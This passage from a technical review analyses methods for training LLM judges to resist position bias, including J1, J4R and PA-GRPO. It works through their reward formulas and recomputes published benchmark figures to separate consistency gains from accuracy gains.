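3. Exchange the two scores, and change every "Answer 1" in the reasons to "Answer 2" and vice versa.
4. Train on the new example as if GPT-4 had written it.

If GPT-4 gave 9 to answer a and 7 to answer b, the training data also includes the same example with b first and the scores 7 and 9. The judge can no longer match the data by favouring one position.

But GPT-4 never judged the answers in the second order. If answer a scored 9 partly because it came first, the swapped copy gives a the same inflated score in the second slot. Training on both copies then teaches the student to overrate a's content, though not to prefer either slot.

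Label balancing takes even fewer resources. Each pair appears once, and the developer arranges the data so that the correct answer is A half of the time and B the other half. The judge then gains nothing by generally favouring one slot, but its verdict on an individual pair may still change when the order is swapped. Duplicating the data so that each pair appears in both orders goes further. However, as Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *J4R*, the training algorithm still treats the two copies as separate, unlinked examples.

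In principle that should be enough, because a judge that matches every label in duplicated data picks the same candidate in both orders. But when the judge cannot tell which candidate is better, always answering A scores the same on average as any other way of guessing, so scoring only for correctness does not discourage it.

### How GRPO learns from sampled verdicts

Most of the newer methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness, so that its answers differ. A program scores each answer. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The strength of the push is called the advantage:

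advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Other terms keep each update small and the model close to its starting point. A judge's answer is a written comparison that ends in A or B, so it is easy to score if the data include the correct choice.

If a judge produces four verdicts on one prompt, three correct and one wrong, and the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct verdict therefore gets an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four verdicts were correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the judge would learn nothing from that prompt.

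Ordinary GRPO can fail to correct position bias because it treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated prompts, which Zheng, Yuan and colleagues call "permutation-blindness". If a judge returns A 99% of the time in either order, 16 samples for each order will all be identical about 85% of the time. When this happens in both orders, the verdicts are all right in one and all wrong in the other, so GRPO has no differences within either group to learn from.

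### Rewarding correctness in both orders

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) put both orders of a pair into the same training batch. Their consistency reward is 1 if the judge is correct in both orders and 0 otherwise.

Let u be the chance of a correct verdict when a comes first, and w the chance when b comes first. If the two verdicts are independent samples, J1's expected reward is u × w. An ordinary correctness reward would give (u + w)/2 per verdict. A judge that always returns A has u = 1 and w = 0, and one that tosses a coin has 0.5 for both. The ordinary reward gives both judges 0.5. J1's reward gives the coin-tosser 0.25 and the other judge 0, so always returning A earns less than guessing.

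The drawback of the stricter reward is that judges earn it less often. A judge that is never right in one order earns zero on every sample in both orders, so GRPO again has no differences in reward to learn from. J1's headline scores also match those of a simpler variant, which Whitehouse and colleagues trained on both orders with the ordinary correctness reward. They include the stricter reward as a comparison.

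J4R takes another route. Xu and colleagues keep the ordinary reward, 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, plus or minus half a point for formatting. They change the advantage instead. Their algorithm, Equivalent Initial State GRPO or EIS-GRPO, samples 16 verdicts in each order and compares every verdict with two groups, all 32 verdicts and the 16 from its own order:

advantage = (r − mean of both orders)/(SD of both orders) + (r − mean of own order)/(SD of own order)

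where r is the verdict's reward and SD is the standard deviation. A smaller example has four verdicts per order. The judge is right three times in one order, the easy one, and once in the other. Leaving out the formatting points, the advantages are:

| Verdict | Joint part | Own-order part | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy order | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Wrong, easy order | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
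| Correct, hard order | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Wrong, hard order | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The rare correct verdict in the hard order is reinforced most strongly. The joint part also helps with the judge that nearly always returns A. Its 16 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones are now in one group, so the wrong ones get a negative advantage even though their own order has no right verdicts to compare them with.

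The formula doesn't quite support Xu and colleagues' description of the joint part as teaching the model that the two orders are equivalent. A standard result for this family of algorithms is that subtracting a different average changes how noisy the updates are but, over many samples, not their direction. Dividing by a different standard deviation only changes how much weight a pair gets. So the joint part adds no preference for agreement as such, and EIS-GRPO still trains the judge toward correct verdicts. When Xu and colleagues used the joint part alone, the judge hardly improved. The formula does not explain the much larger improvement they report from combining the two parts.

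### Adding a reward for agreement

Permutation-Aware GRPO, or PA-GRPO, does reward agreement directly. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues sample eight verdicts in each order and match them by number, so that the third verdict with a first has the third verdict with b first as its partner. Leaving out small terms for length and format, the reward for each verdict is

r = correctness + λ × agreement

Correctness is +1 or −1. Agreement is +1 if the verdict and its partner pick the same candidate, and −1 if they pick different ones. The weight λ is 1 by default. The advantage then compares each reward with the mean of both orders together:

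advantage = (r − mean of both orders) / (SD of both orders)

If the rewards barely differ, the algorithm sets all the advantages to zero. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues call this the cross-permutation advantage.

Here is one invented pair of candidates, a and b, with four verdicts for each order. Candidate a is correct. When b comes first, a verdict of "B" is a vote for a.

| Sample | a first | b first | Rewards | Advantages |
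|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, picks a | B, picks a | 2 and 2 | +0.90 and +0.90 |
| 2 | A, picks a | A, picks b | 0 and −2 | −0.54 and −1.98 |
| 3 | A, picks a | B, picks a | 2 and 2 | +0.90 and +0.90 |
| 4 | B, picks b | A, picks b | 0 and 0 | −0.54 and −0.54 |

The eight rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1.39. Training makes the correct verdict in sample 2 less likely, because its partner picked the other candidate. That verdict gets the same advantage as the two wrong verdicts in sample 4, which lose reward for being wrong but gain the same amount for agreeing with each other. The wrong verdict in sample 2 gets a much lower advantage because it is both wrong and inconsistent.

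At its default weight, PA-GRPO doesn't encourage consistent errors, though it might appear to. If the judge is right in the other order, a correct verdict gets a reward of 2 and a wrong one gets −2. If the judge is wrong in the other order, the reward is 0 either way. Being right instead of wrong therefore raises the expected reward by 4w, where w is the chance that the judge is right in the other order. With J1's reward, the gain is w. Both gains are proportional to w, so the two rewards create the same incentive apart from scale, which the advantage formula mostly cancels.

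But the gain from being right depends on the weight λ. In general it is 2 + 2λ(2w − 1). At λ = 0.5 this is 1 + 2w, which is always positive. At λ = 2 it is 8w − 2, which is negative when w is below one quarter. On such a pair the judge gets a higher reward for being wrong in both orders than for being right in one. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, and chose 1 as the best balance between accuracy and consistency.

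They chose training pairs by running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the data in both orders and keeping only the pairs on which its verdict flipped. This is efficient, since those pairs are the most useful for teaching a judge about order. But it also removes every pair on which the model was wrong in both orders, including any it got wrong because of a strong preference for long answers.

### Correct verdicts or matching verdicts?

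The methods so far all check verdicts against a label. If a judge were rewarded only for giving the same verdict in both orders, one that always picks the longer answer would earn the maximum reward, whether or not the longer answer is better.

Suppose the longer answer is correct on 60% of pairs. The average reward per verdict for four simple judges, without the terms for format and length, would be:

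| Judge | Each verdict correct (J4R) | Both verdicts correct (J1) | Correctness plus agreement (PA-GRPO) | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the first slot | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If the reward depends only on whether a judge's verdicts agree when the answers are swapped, a judge that always picks the longer answer scores as well as a perfect judge. Training would not change this judge, because all its verdicts earn the same reward and so every advantage is zero.

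Rewarding agreement between the two orders would change a judge that still flips, but not necessarily for the better. In the pair discussed above, a wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. When a comes first, verdicts for b match those from the other order slightly more often than verdicts for a do, so training at first shifts the judge slightly towards b in that order. When b comes first, verdicts for a match much more often, so training shifts the judge strongly towards a. If training could adjust this pair in isolation, the judge would end up choosing a in both orders, as it would if the two probabilities were averaged. Rewarding agreement therefore trains the judge to give the averaged verdict, including whatever preference for length the average contained.

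Correctness rewards at least give a judge that picks the longer answer a reason to improve, since it earns 0.6 and a perfect judge earns 1, but they don't rule out length as a shortcut. On pairs where a judge cannot assess quality, picking the longer answer earns 0.1 more than guessing at random under ordinary correctness and 0.35 more under J1's reward. J1's stricter reward gives any stable cue a bigger advantage over guessing, because a stable cue is either right in both orders or wrong in both, while independent guesses are often right in only one.

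It also matters where the labels come from:

- In J4R, a maths or logic problem has a known answer, and the correct candidate is the one that reached it.
- J1 uses 5,000 maths problems of this kind and 17,000 chat prompts. For the chat prompts, Whitehouse and colleagues had a model answer a distorted version of the request and labelled the result as worse.
- For pairwise judging, PA-GRPO uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. If the voters favoured long answers, a judge could earn full marks for correctness by favouring them too.

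Two methods from 2026 reward other kinds of consistency. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the label with one that the judge produces itself. The judge compares a pair several times, and the algorithm averages the votes, counting −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second. It then adds the average of the labels it gave the pair in earlier training rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. In one example from the paper, the current votes average −0.2 and the earlier labels average +0.5, so the second answer becomes the label. Verdicts that match the label receive a reward of 1, and the others receive −1. Matching verdicts whose written critiques most resemble the rest receive a bonus of 0.1.

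The reward formula measures consistency between repeated runs and between rounds of training, but does not compare the two orders. A judge that always picks the longer answer, or always picks the first slot, would receive the full reward because its votes are unanimous and become the label. Liang and colleagues nevertheless report less position bias after training. Perhaps steadier reasoning reduces this bias as a side effect.

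*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge in three stages. The judge first learns from worked examples to follow explicit scoring criteria. It is then trained with direct preference optimization, which uses a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The preferred response is a judgement that stays the same when order, length or formatting changes, and the rejected one is a judgement swayed by such a feature. Finally, GRPO rewards the judge when its pairwise verdict agrees with the scores it gives the same answers one at a time.

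That last reward implies order-swap invariance, because if the verdict in each order matches the same pair of separate scores, the two verdicts must match each other. But a judge that scored answers by length and also picked the longer one in comparisons would still earn the full reward. Any protection against length bias must come from the middle stage, which is unusual among these methods in targeting more than order.

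### Invariance by construction

A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect its scores. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise version of J1, which gives each answer a score from 0 to 10. Their training data contain pairs of answers but no correct scores, so the judge receives a reward of 1 when it gives the better answer the higher score. It can still give both answers the same score, as the 8B model did on 8.0% of pairs in JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. The 8B model also tended to give the two answers closer scores than a pairwise version did, probably because it never sees them together.

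A judge can be designed to ignore order while still considering both candidates together. A language model normally gets information about order from two sources. Position encodings mark where each word stands in the prompt. The attention mask, which controls which words can influence which, lets each word draw only on earlier ones, so the second candidate's words can draw on the first candidate's but not the reverse. A permutation-invariant architecture removes both of these differences between the candidates, so the model processes them as an unordered set.

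PINE, from *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), makes an existing model ignore the order of candidates without retraining. It lets the candidates attend to each other in both directions and arranges them by how strongly the model attends to them instead of by their order in the prompt. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) adapts a pretrained model with a new attention mask and position encodings designed for sets. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with judges available only through a company's interface. For those judges, averaging over both orders gives the same guarantee but requires a second call.

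The guarantee covers only order. If the prompt calls the candidates "A" and "B", the letters are part of the text, and the model may still be biased toward whichever candidate is labeled A.

Within that limit, the guarantee is much stronger than anything training provides. A model that reads its candidates as a set gives the same verdict in both orders on legal briefs, computer code or random text, because the symmetry comes from how it computes rather than what it has learned. J1, J4R and PA-GRPO only reduce flips on the pairs they sample, mostly chat, maths and logic, and their algorithms don't limit the order term on other material.

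## When verdicts stop flipping, do they become correct?

When verdicts stop flipping, some become correct in both orders and the rest become wrong in both. The papers on these training methods don't report how many pairs had each outcome, but we can work it out from their tables, because subtracting consistent accuracy from consistency gives the rate of consistent errors. In J4R's results, the judge gained about five consistently correct verdicts for every three additional consistent errors.

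### Where J4R's flips went

JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Xu and colleagues started from an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B, and trained it with EIS-GRPO. Consistency rose from 68.86% to 81.14% and consistent accuracy from 49.14% to 56.86%. These percentages convert into whole pairs:

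| JudgeBench | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 172 | 199 | +27 |
| Wrong in both orders | 69 | 85 | +16 |
| Flips | 109 | 66 | −43 |

The consistently wrong rate therefore rose from 19.7% to 24.3%. The pattern is nearly the same on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 harder pairs that Xu and colleagues built. Consistency rose from 68.58% to 80.51%, consistent accuracy from 37.69% to 45.04%, and the consistently wrong rate from 30.9% to 35.5%. This means 177 fewer pairs flipped, 109 more were right in both orders, and 68 more were wrong in both.

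To see whether the judge's verdicts became more accurate overall, one needs its average accuracy across the two orders. J4R's tables leave this out, but it follows from the other two numbers, because half of the verdicts on flipped pairs are correct:

average accuracy = consistent accuracy + ½ × flip rate

provided there are no ties or invalid outputs. On JudgeBench this gives 64.7% before training and 66.3% after. Out of 700 verdicts, two per pair, 11 more were correct. On ReasoningJudgeBench the average went from 53.4% to 54.8%.

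Consistent accuracy equals average accuracy minus half the flip rate, so cutting the flip rate by two points raises consistent accuracy by one point, even if the judge is right no more often than before. This is why consistent accuracy improved so much more than average accuracy. On JudgeBench, consistent accuracy rose 7.7 points, of which 6.1 came from fewer flips and only 1.6 from better average accuracy.

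The same calculation puts the alternatives that Xu and colleagues tried in a different light. All of them start from the same judge. The average accuracies below are implied by the formula, and all figures are percentages:

| Training | JudgeBench: consistency / consistent accuracy | Implied average | ReasoningJudgeBench: consistency / consistent accuracy | Implied average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
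| None | 68.9 / 49.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 / 37.7 | 53.4 |
| Imitating a larger model's judgements | 62.9 / 42.9 | 61.4 | 57.1 / 33.0 | 54.4 |
| Direct preference optimization | 68.3 / 46.6 | 62.4 | 69.7 / 38.8 | 54.0 |
| GRPO, balanced labels | 73.4 / 52.0 | 65.3 | 75.5 / 41.3 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, every pair in both orders | 77.7 / 51.7 | 62.9 | 78.0 / 42.0 | 53.0 |
| EIS-GRPO | 81.1 / 56.9 | 66.3 | 80.5 / 45.0 | 54.8 |

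On ReasoningJudgeBench, every judge has an implied average between 53% and 55%, a little better than a coin toss, but consistency ranges from 57% to 81%. The differences in the judges' consistent accuracy come almost entirely from how often they flip.

Training on every pair in both orders looks even worse on JudgeBench. The two published columns show only improvement, with consistency up by nearly nine points and consistent accuracy up by 2.6, but the implied average accuracy fell by 1.9. In whole pairs, there were 31 fewer flips, 9 more pairs right in both orders and 22 more wrong in both.

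The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. In a separate table for ReasoningJudgeBench, J4R and GPT-4o have almost the same consistent accuracy, 45.0% and 45.3%, but J4R is consistent on 81.0% of pairs and GPT-4o on 73.5%. GPT-4o's implied average is therefore about four points higher. GPT-4.1-mini is about as consistent as J4R, at 80.3%, but wrong in both orders on only 23.7% of pairs, against J4R's 35.9%. (This table gives slightly different figures for the untrained judge too, which would shrink J4R's gain in average accuracy from 1.4 points to 0.4.)

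These consistent errors should not all be attributed to length bias. For each question in ReasoningJudgeBench, Xu and colleagues kept the correct and incorrect answers that were closest in length. A judge that fails on this benchmark is more likely to have misjudged the reasoning or relied on some other surface feature.

### A judge with more to gain

PA-GRPO produced much larger gains in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had flipped on three quarters of MT-Bench pairs before training. Consistency rose from 25.2% to 88.0%, and consistent accuracy rose from 22.2% to 71.7%. The consistently wrong rate also rose, from 3.0% to 16.3%. The flip rate therefore fell by 62.8 points, with 49.5 points becoming correct verdicts and 13.3 becoming consistent errors.

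PA-GRPO's tables do report average accuracy, so the formula can be checked against them:

| Benchmark | Judge | Average from the formula | Reported average | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | untrained | 59.6 | 59.6 | 3.0 |
| | trained | 77.7 | 77.6 | 16.3 |
| PreferenceBench | untrained | 60.8 | 60.8 | 0.5 |
| | trained | 86.2 | 86.2 | 7.4 |
| RewardBench | untrained | 60.5 | 60.5 | 5.3 |
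| | trained | 71.0 | 71.0 | 20.4 |
| JudgeBench | untrained | 38.7 | 35.0 | – |
| | trained | 53.3 | 57.1 | – |

The formula holds to within a tenth of a point on three benchmarks but fails on JudgeBench. Invalid outputs lower accuracy, so they could explain the untrained judge's figure there, but not the trained judge's, which is higher than the formula's result. That can't happen if all three measures cover the same outputs, because a judge that is right in exactly one order has changed its verdict. Some of the measures may leave out invalid outputs while others count them. Whatever the reason, PA-GRPO's JudgeBench figures don't support this kind of calculation.

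The headline comparison also somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the untrained judge gave its verdict immediately while the trained one reasoned first. Simply asking the untrained judge to reason first raised its consistency on MT-Bench to 68.2% and its accuracy to 68.7%. But most of the gain remained when both judges answered immediately, with training raising consistency from 25.2% to 85.5% and accuracy from 59.6% to 75.1%.

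Many more flips turned into correct verdicts here than with J4R, probably because position bias was hiding preferences that were mostly right. The PriDe correction, which involves no retraining, raised the same judge's MT-Bench accuracy from 59.6% to 65.6%. About four in five of the flips it removed became correct verdicts, close to the proportion for PA-GRPO. J4R started from a judge that already flipped much less, on material where its verdicts were often little better than chance, so there were fewer correct preferences to uncover.

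### What does the reward for agreement add?

Most of this improvement doesn't depend on rewarding agreement. With ordinary GRPO, which rewards only correct verdicts, Llama reached 75.7% average accuracy and 80.6% consistency on MT-Bench. When Zheng and colleagues added only the agreement reward, consistency rose to 83.1% but average accuracy fell to 75.2%. Flips decreased by 2.5 points, while consistently correct verdicts increased by 1.1 points and consistent errors by 1.4.

 

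The formula's result differs from the reported accuracy by up to 0.6 points in these two rows, about as much as the drop, so the safest reading is that accuracy did not change. On PreferenceBench, accuracy rose by 0.4 points, and on RewardBench it fell by 0.3.

Doubling the weight on agreement in the full method raised MT-Bench consistency slightly, from 88.0% to 88.6%, but lowered consistent accuracy from 71.7% to 70.5%, so the consistently wrong rate rose from 16.3% to 18.1%. Average accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points on each of the paper's seven benchmarks, three of which are multiple-choice tests.

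J1 makes a similar comparison on far more data. Whitehouse and colleagues trained two versions of an 8B judge on both orders of every pair, one with the ordinary correctness reward and one with a reward that requires a correct verdict in both orders. On PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs, the stricter reward cut flips from 36.8% to 28.7% and raised consistent accuracy from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy within each order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4% in one and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the other. The share of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders rose by three to six points, depending on how invalid outputs are counted.

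On JudgeBench, the stricter reward raised average accuracy by 1.2 points, which is only about eight of the 700 verdicts on 350 pairs. The order effect reversed but stayed about as large. The judge was 11.7 points more accurate in one order with the ordinary reward, and 12.3 points more accurate in the other order with the stricter reward.

The complete training methods, however, produced large gains. J1 raised the 8B model's accuracy on RewardBench from 69.5% to 85.7%, and the 70B model's on PPE Correctness from 65.7% to 72.9%, using the ordinary correctness reward. PA-GRPO's full method also beat ordinary GRPO on MT-Bench, by 1.9 points of accuracy and 7.4 of consistency, so its two components seem to work better together than the agreement reward does alone. Overall, most of the improvement in correctness appears to come from the labels. Adding pressure for consistency mainly produces stable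 verdicts on pairs the judge was undecided about, and those verdicts are wrong almost as often as they are right.

### Pairwise and pointwise judges compared

Whitehouse and colleagues count a tie between a pointwise judge's two scores as the counterpart of a flip, since neither yields a usable winner. By that standard their pointwise judges do very well. In the table below, the last column gives half credit for a tie and uses the mean of the two orders for pairwise judges:

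| Judge | Benchmark | Consistently correct | Flips or ties | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, stricter reward | PPE Correctness | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 |
| 8B pointwise | PPE Correctness | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 |
| 8B pairwise, stricter reward | JudgeBench | 45.4 | 26.0 | 58.5 |
| 8B pointwise | JudgeBench | 57.7 | 8.0 | 61.7 |
| 70B pairwise, both orders | PPE Correctness | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.6 |
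| 70B pointwise | PPE Correctness | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |
| 70B pairwise, both orders | JudgeBench | 60.0 | 20.6 | 70.8 |
| 70B pointwise | JudgeBench | 60.0 | 16.6 | 68.3 |

On PPE Correctness, the 8B pointwise judge leads the pairwise judge by ten points in consistent accuracy but barely leads in average accuracy. It decides more pairs, but many of the extra decisions are wrong. It prefers the worse answer on 36.8% of pairs, compared with at most 27.4% for the pairwise judge. On JudgeBench it keeps a lead of about three points. At 70B, the pairwise judges are slightly more accurate on average. Averaging several sampled scores for each answer reduces ties further and raises consistent accuracy.

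### Totals hide what happened to each pair

All these sums compare totals before and after training. The 43 fewer flips on JudgeBench could mean that J4R stopped flipping on 43 pairs, or that it stopped on 60 and began flipping on 17 others. Some of the 16 additional consistent errors may be pairs that the judge used to get right in both orders. Telling these possibilities apart would require the individual verdicts from before and after training.

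The newly settled pairs are probably also harder, because flips are most common where the judge rates the candidates nearly equally. Even training that works as intended should therefore produce more mistakes on these pairs. Before training, 71% of the judge's consistent verdicts on JudgeBench were correct. If the net changes are taken at face value, 27 of the 43 additional consistent verdicts (63%) were correct. This gap is not evidence that training made the judge more biased. A useful control would be the untrained judge with its probabilities averaged over both orders, because averaging settles flips without any further training.

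Training can also reduce accuracy on other material. J4R was trained on maths and logic problems, and its score on HHH, a chat benchmark about helpfulness and safety, fell from 83.26% to 77.83%. It also lost 2.3 points on judging long answers to open questions, but gained 2.7 on judging summaries. Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to specialisation. That seems plausible, since the same training improved all three scores when applied to a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without consistency figures for these benchmarks, one can't tell whether the HHH score fell because more verdicts flipped or because more were wrong in both orders.

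### What a flip was good for

A flip is a fault, but it is also a sign that the comparison was close or too hard for the judge. Xu and colleagues compared 11 judges on four benchmarks and found that consistency was lowest where the task was hardest.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two judges compared two answers to a prompt asking why a healthy man might go to hospital every day, and why that question is interesting. The judge trained with ordinary GRPO chose whichever answer came first. In one order, it went back and forth in its written reasoning, called both answers good, and then wrote, "I think I need to make a decision here." The PA-GRPO judge chose the same answer in both orders. When that answer came first, the judge's reasons were that the answer listed more possible explanations and made more points about why the question was interesting. That answer may well be better,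 but those reasons would favour a longer list even if it were worse.

If a human reviews only the pairs on which a judge flips, training the judge to flip less can leave more errors uncaught. Assuming the reviewer is always right, a reviewer using the untrained CompassJudger would check 109 JudgeBench pairs and miss 69 errors. With J4R, the reviewer would check only 66 pairs but miss 85 errors. For PA-GRPO on MT-Bench, the share of consistent verdicts that are correct fell from 88% to 81%, although the trained judge gives a consistent verdict on three and a half times as many pairs. If no one reviews the flips and a single verdict is used as a training reward, the trained judges are better because their average accuracy is higher.

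*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates how likely a panel of judges is to be wrong about a particular pair, without using human labels. Its risk score combines the panel's uncertainty, how much each judge differs from the others, and how sensitive the verdict is to changes such as swapping the answers. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where the swap was the only such change, the majority vote of 17 judges disagreed with the human label 34.3% of the time. Among the half of the pairs with the lowest risk scores, it disagreed 19.5% of the time. In one case, every judge voted for A but the human label was B. The panel's agreement would not have flagged this pair, but its sensitivity was among the highest in the data.

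The score mixes three signals, so these results don't show how much the swap contributes alone. The score's advantage over the best simpler measure was larger on the three benchmarks that included swaps than on the two that didn't, but two of those three are small.

Invariance training would weaken this signal. A judge could still express doubt through its probabilities, for instance by giving a candidate a 52% chance in both orders, but a reward for matching verdicts discourages that. Two verdicts sampled at 52% agree only about half the time, so the judge gets more reward by becoming nearly certain, whichever candidate it favors.

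When there is little to choose between two answers, a judge may settle on the longer one. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared them with the verdicts of 12 judges. Both the people and the judges could declare a tie. When the human annotator called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Across all comparisons, judges favoured the longer answer 64.9% of the time and humans 60.2%.

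If neither length nor anything that comes with it influenced these verdicts, the figure would be near 50%. Length itself may not be the cause, because longer answers also tend to contain more. Some of the ties may also be debatable, because a single annotator labelled each pair. None of the 12 judges had been trained with the methods above. Still, J4R and PA-GRPO require a choice between A and B with no option to tie, and one way for a judge to make the same choice in both orders is to prefer the longer answer.

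Other common safeguards, such as checking whether several judges agree or reading their reasons, may not catch such verdicts. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges in PRIMEAPE all agreed on a verdict that the human annotator rejected, and in 57% of those cases they preferred one answer where the annotator saw a tie. When Mikhailov and colleagues showed people only the written reasons behind a wrong verdict, the readers identified the judge's choice 87% of the time and found support for the correct verdict 2% of the time.

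## Does trained invariance hold beyond the swap used in training?

Trained invariance carries over fairly well to new pairs of answers, but much less reliably to new ways of rearranging the prompt. For example, a judge can give the same verdict when two answers swap positions but a different one when only their letter labels are swapped.

In most papers on judge training, the judge trains on one collection of answers and is then tested on another with the same swap. The test counts how often the judge's verdict flips. This covers new pairs but not new transformations, which would require changing something that training left alone. Learning to ignore one transformation doesn't guarantee that a judge will ignore any other.

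### New pairs, same swap

Xu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues report that J4R and PA-GRPO, respectively, became more consistent on benchmarks outside their training data. The evidence for PA-GRPO is broader because Zheng and colleagues trained three models on pairs from Chatbot Arena and tested each on four other benchmarks. Consistency rose in all twelve combinations. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 70.2% to 89.6% on PreferenceBench and from 45.5% to 70.0% on JudgeBench. It was trained on pairs where Llama had flipped its verdict, so a judge can gain from practising on another model's failures.

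All three trained judges were least consistent on JudgeBench, at 58% to 75%, compared with 83% to 92% elsewhere. One explanation is weaker transfer, since JudgeBench's questions on maths, code and specialist knowledge resemble Chatbot Arena less than MT-Bench's chat prompts do. But JudgeBench is also harder, and off-the-shelf judges tend to flip more on it too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 16 judges on both benchmarks and found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench.

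Some judges depend on order far more on one kind of material than on another. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compares five trained judges, including its own, Rubric-ARM, which learned from pairs in randomly shuffled order. Each judge ran on six benchmarks three times: in the original order, with every pair swapped, and with each pair swapped at random. The order gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of the three accuracies, in percentage points:

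| Judge | RewardBench Chat | InfoBench | PPE-IFEval | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 8.2 | 11.9 | 46.2 | 22.08 |
| RM-R1-7B, DeepSeek version | 4.4 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 6.15 |
| RM-R1-7B, Qwen version | 0.9 | 11.9 | 4.8 | 4.58 |
| Rubric-RM | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.47 |
| Rubric-ARM | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.27 |

The Qwen version of RM-R1-7B appears free of order effects on chat, but its gap is nearly 12 points on InfoBench, which tests whether answers follow detailed instructions. Rubric-ARM, which was trained with plain shuffling, has small gaps on all six benchmarks. This is encouraging for shuffling, but the judges also differ in base model, data and training method, and there is no version of Rubric-ARM trained without shuffling to compare it with.

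These gaps are also net figures, so flips in opposite directions can cancel out, and chance affects them. With random swapping, accuracy should fall roughly midway between the two fixed orders. The DeepSeek version of RM-R1-7B scored 79.0% and 70.6% on FollowBench in the fixed orders but 69.7% with random swapping, about five points below the midpoint. Differences of a point or two between judges therefore mean little.

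An order effect can also depend on a single feature of the answers. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges declared a tie every time they compared two identical plain answers, in either order. But when only one answer had citation-like formatting, its win rate depended on its position. Identical answers are a weak control, as Gondara and colleagues' results showed, but a swap test without citations could easily have missed this effect.

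### Letters and positions

In an ordinary swap test, an answer's letter and position change together. PA-GRPO trained its judges only on this combined swap. Zheng and colleagues then tested the trained Llama judge on each change separately. This is one of the few direct tests of a judge on a transformation it wasn't trained on.

A simple model helps to interpret the results. Split the order term p into a pull towards the first position, s, and a pull towards the letter A, t. If the two simply add up, the log-odds that candidate a wins are:

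| What moves | Shown first | Shown second | Log-odds that a wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a, labelled A | b, labelled B | d + s + t |
| Letters and positions (trained swap) | b, labelled A | a, labelled B | d − s − t |
| Letters only | a, labelled B | b, labelled A | d + s − t |
| Positions only | b, labelled B | a, labelled A | d − s + t |

The trained swap changes the log-odds only through the sum s + t. Training can bring that sum to zero either by removing both pulls or by making them cancel. Suppose d = 0.5, s = 1 and t = −1. The log-odds are then 0.5 both in the original prompt and after the trained swap, so the judge looks invariant. But they rise to 2.5 when only the letters move. When only the positions move, they fall to −1.5 and the verdict flips.

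The trained judge's consistency, in per cent, was:

| Benchmark | Trained swap | Letters only | Positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 88.0 | 92.2 | 85.1 |
| RewardBench | 82.7 | 87.5 | 82.0 |
| PreferenceBench | 87.2 | 62.8 | 66.9 |
| JudgeBench | 58.3 | 79.0 | 45.5 |

On PreferenceBench, the judge flipped on 12.8% of pairs under the trained swap, 37.2% when only letters moved and 33.1% when only positions moved. If the simple model is roughly right, the pulls of letter and position oppose each other on many pairs, and part of the judge's apparent invariance comes from the two cancelling out. If they usually had the same direction, the trained swap would combine them and cause the most flips rather than by far the fewest.

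A more mundane explanation is that the judge may treat "A" as another name for the first answer, because the first answer was labelled A in every training prompt. If the first answer is instead labelled B, the judge could prefer it and still return A. This would be a labelling mistake, and the judge's preference between the answers might still be stable.

Accuracy on PreferenceBench was 86.2% under the trained swap, 74.9% when letters moved and 74.2% when positions moved. Each figure averages the original prompt with an altered one. If the judge was right about 86% of the time on the original prompts, it was right only about 63% of the time when letters or positions moved. Either a leftover bias towards one position or labelling mistakes could explain this drop, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. The direction of the errors could, because only a leftover bias would push verdicts towards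 one position.

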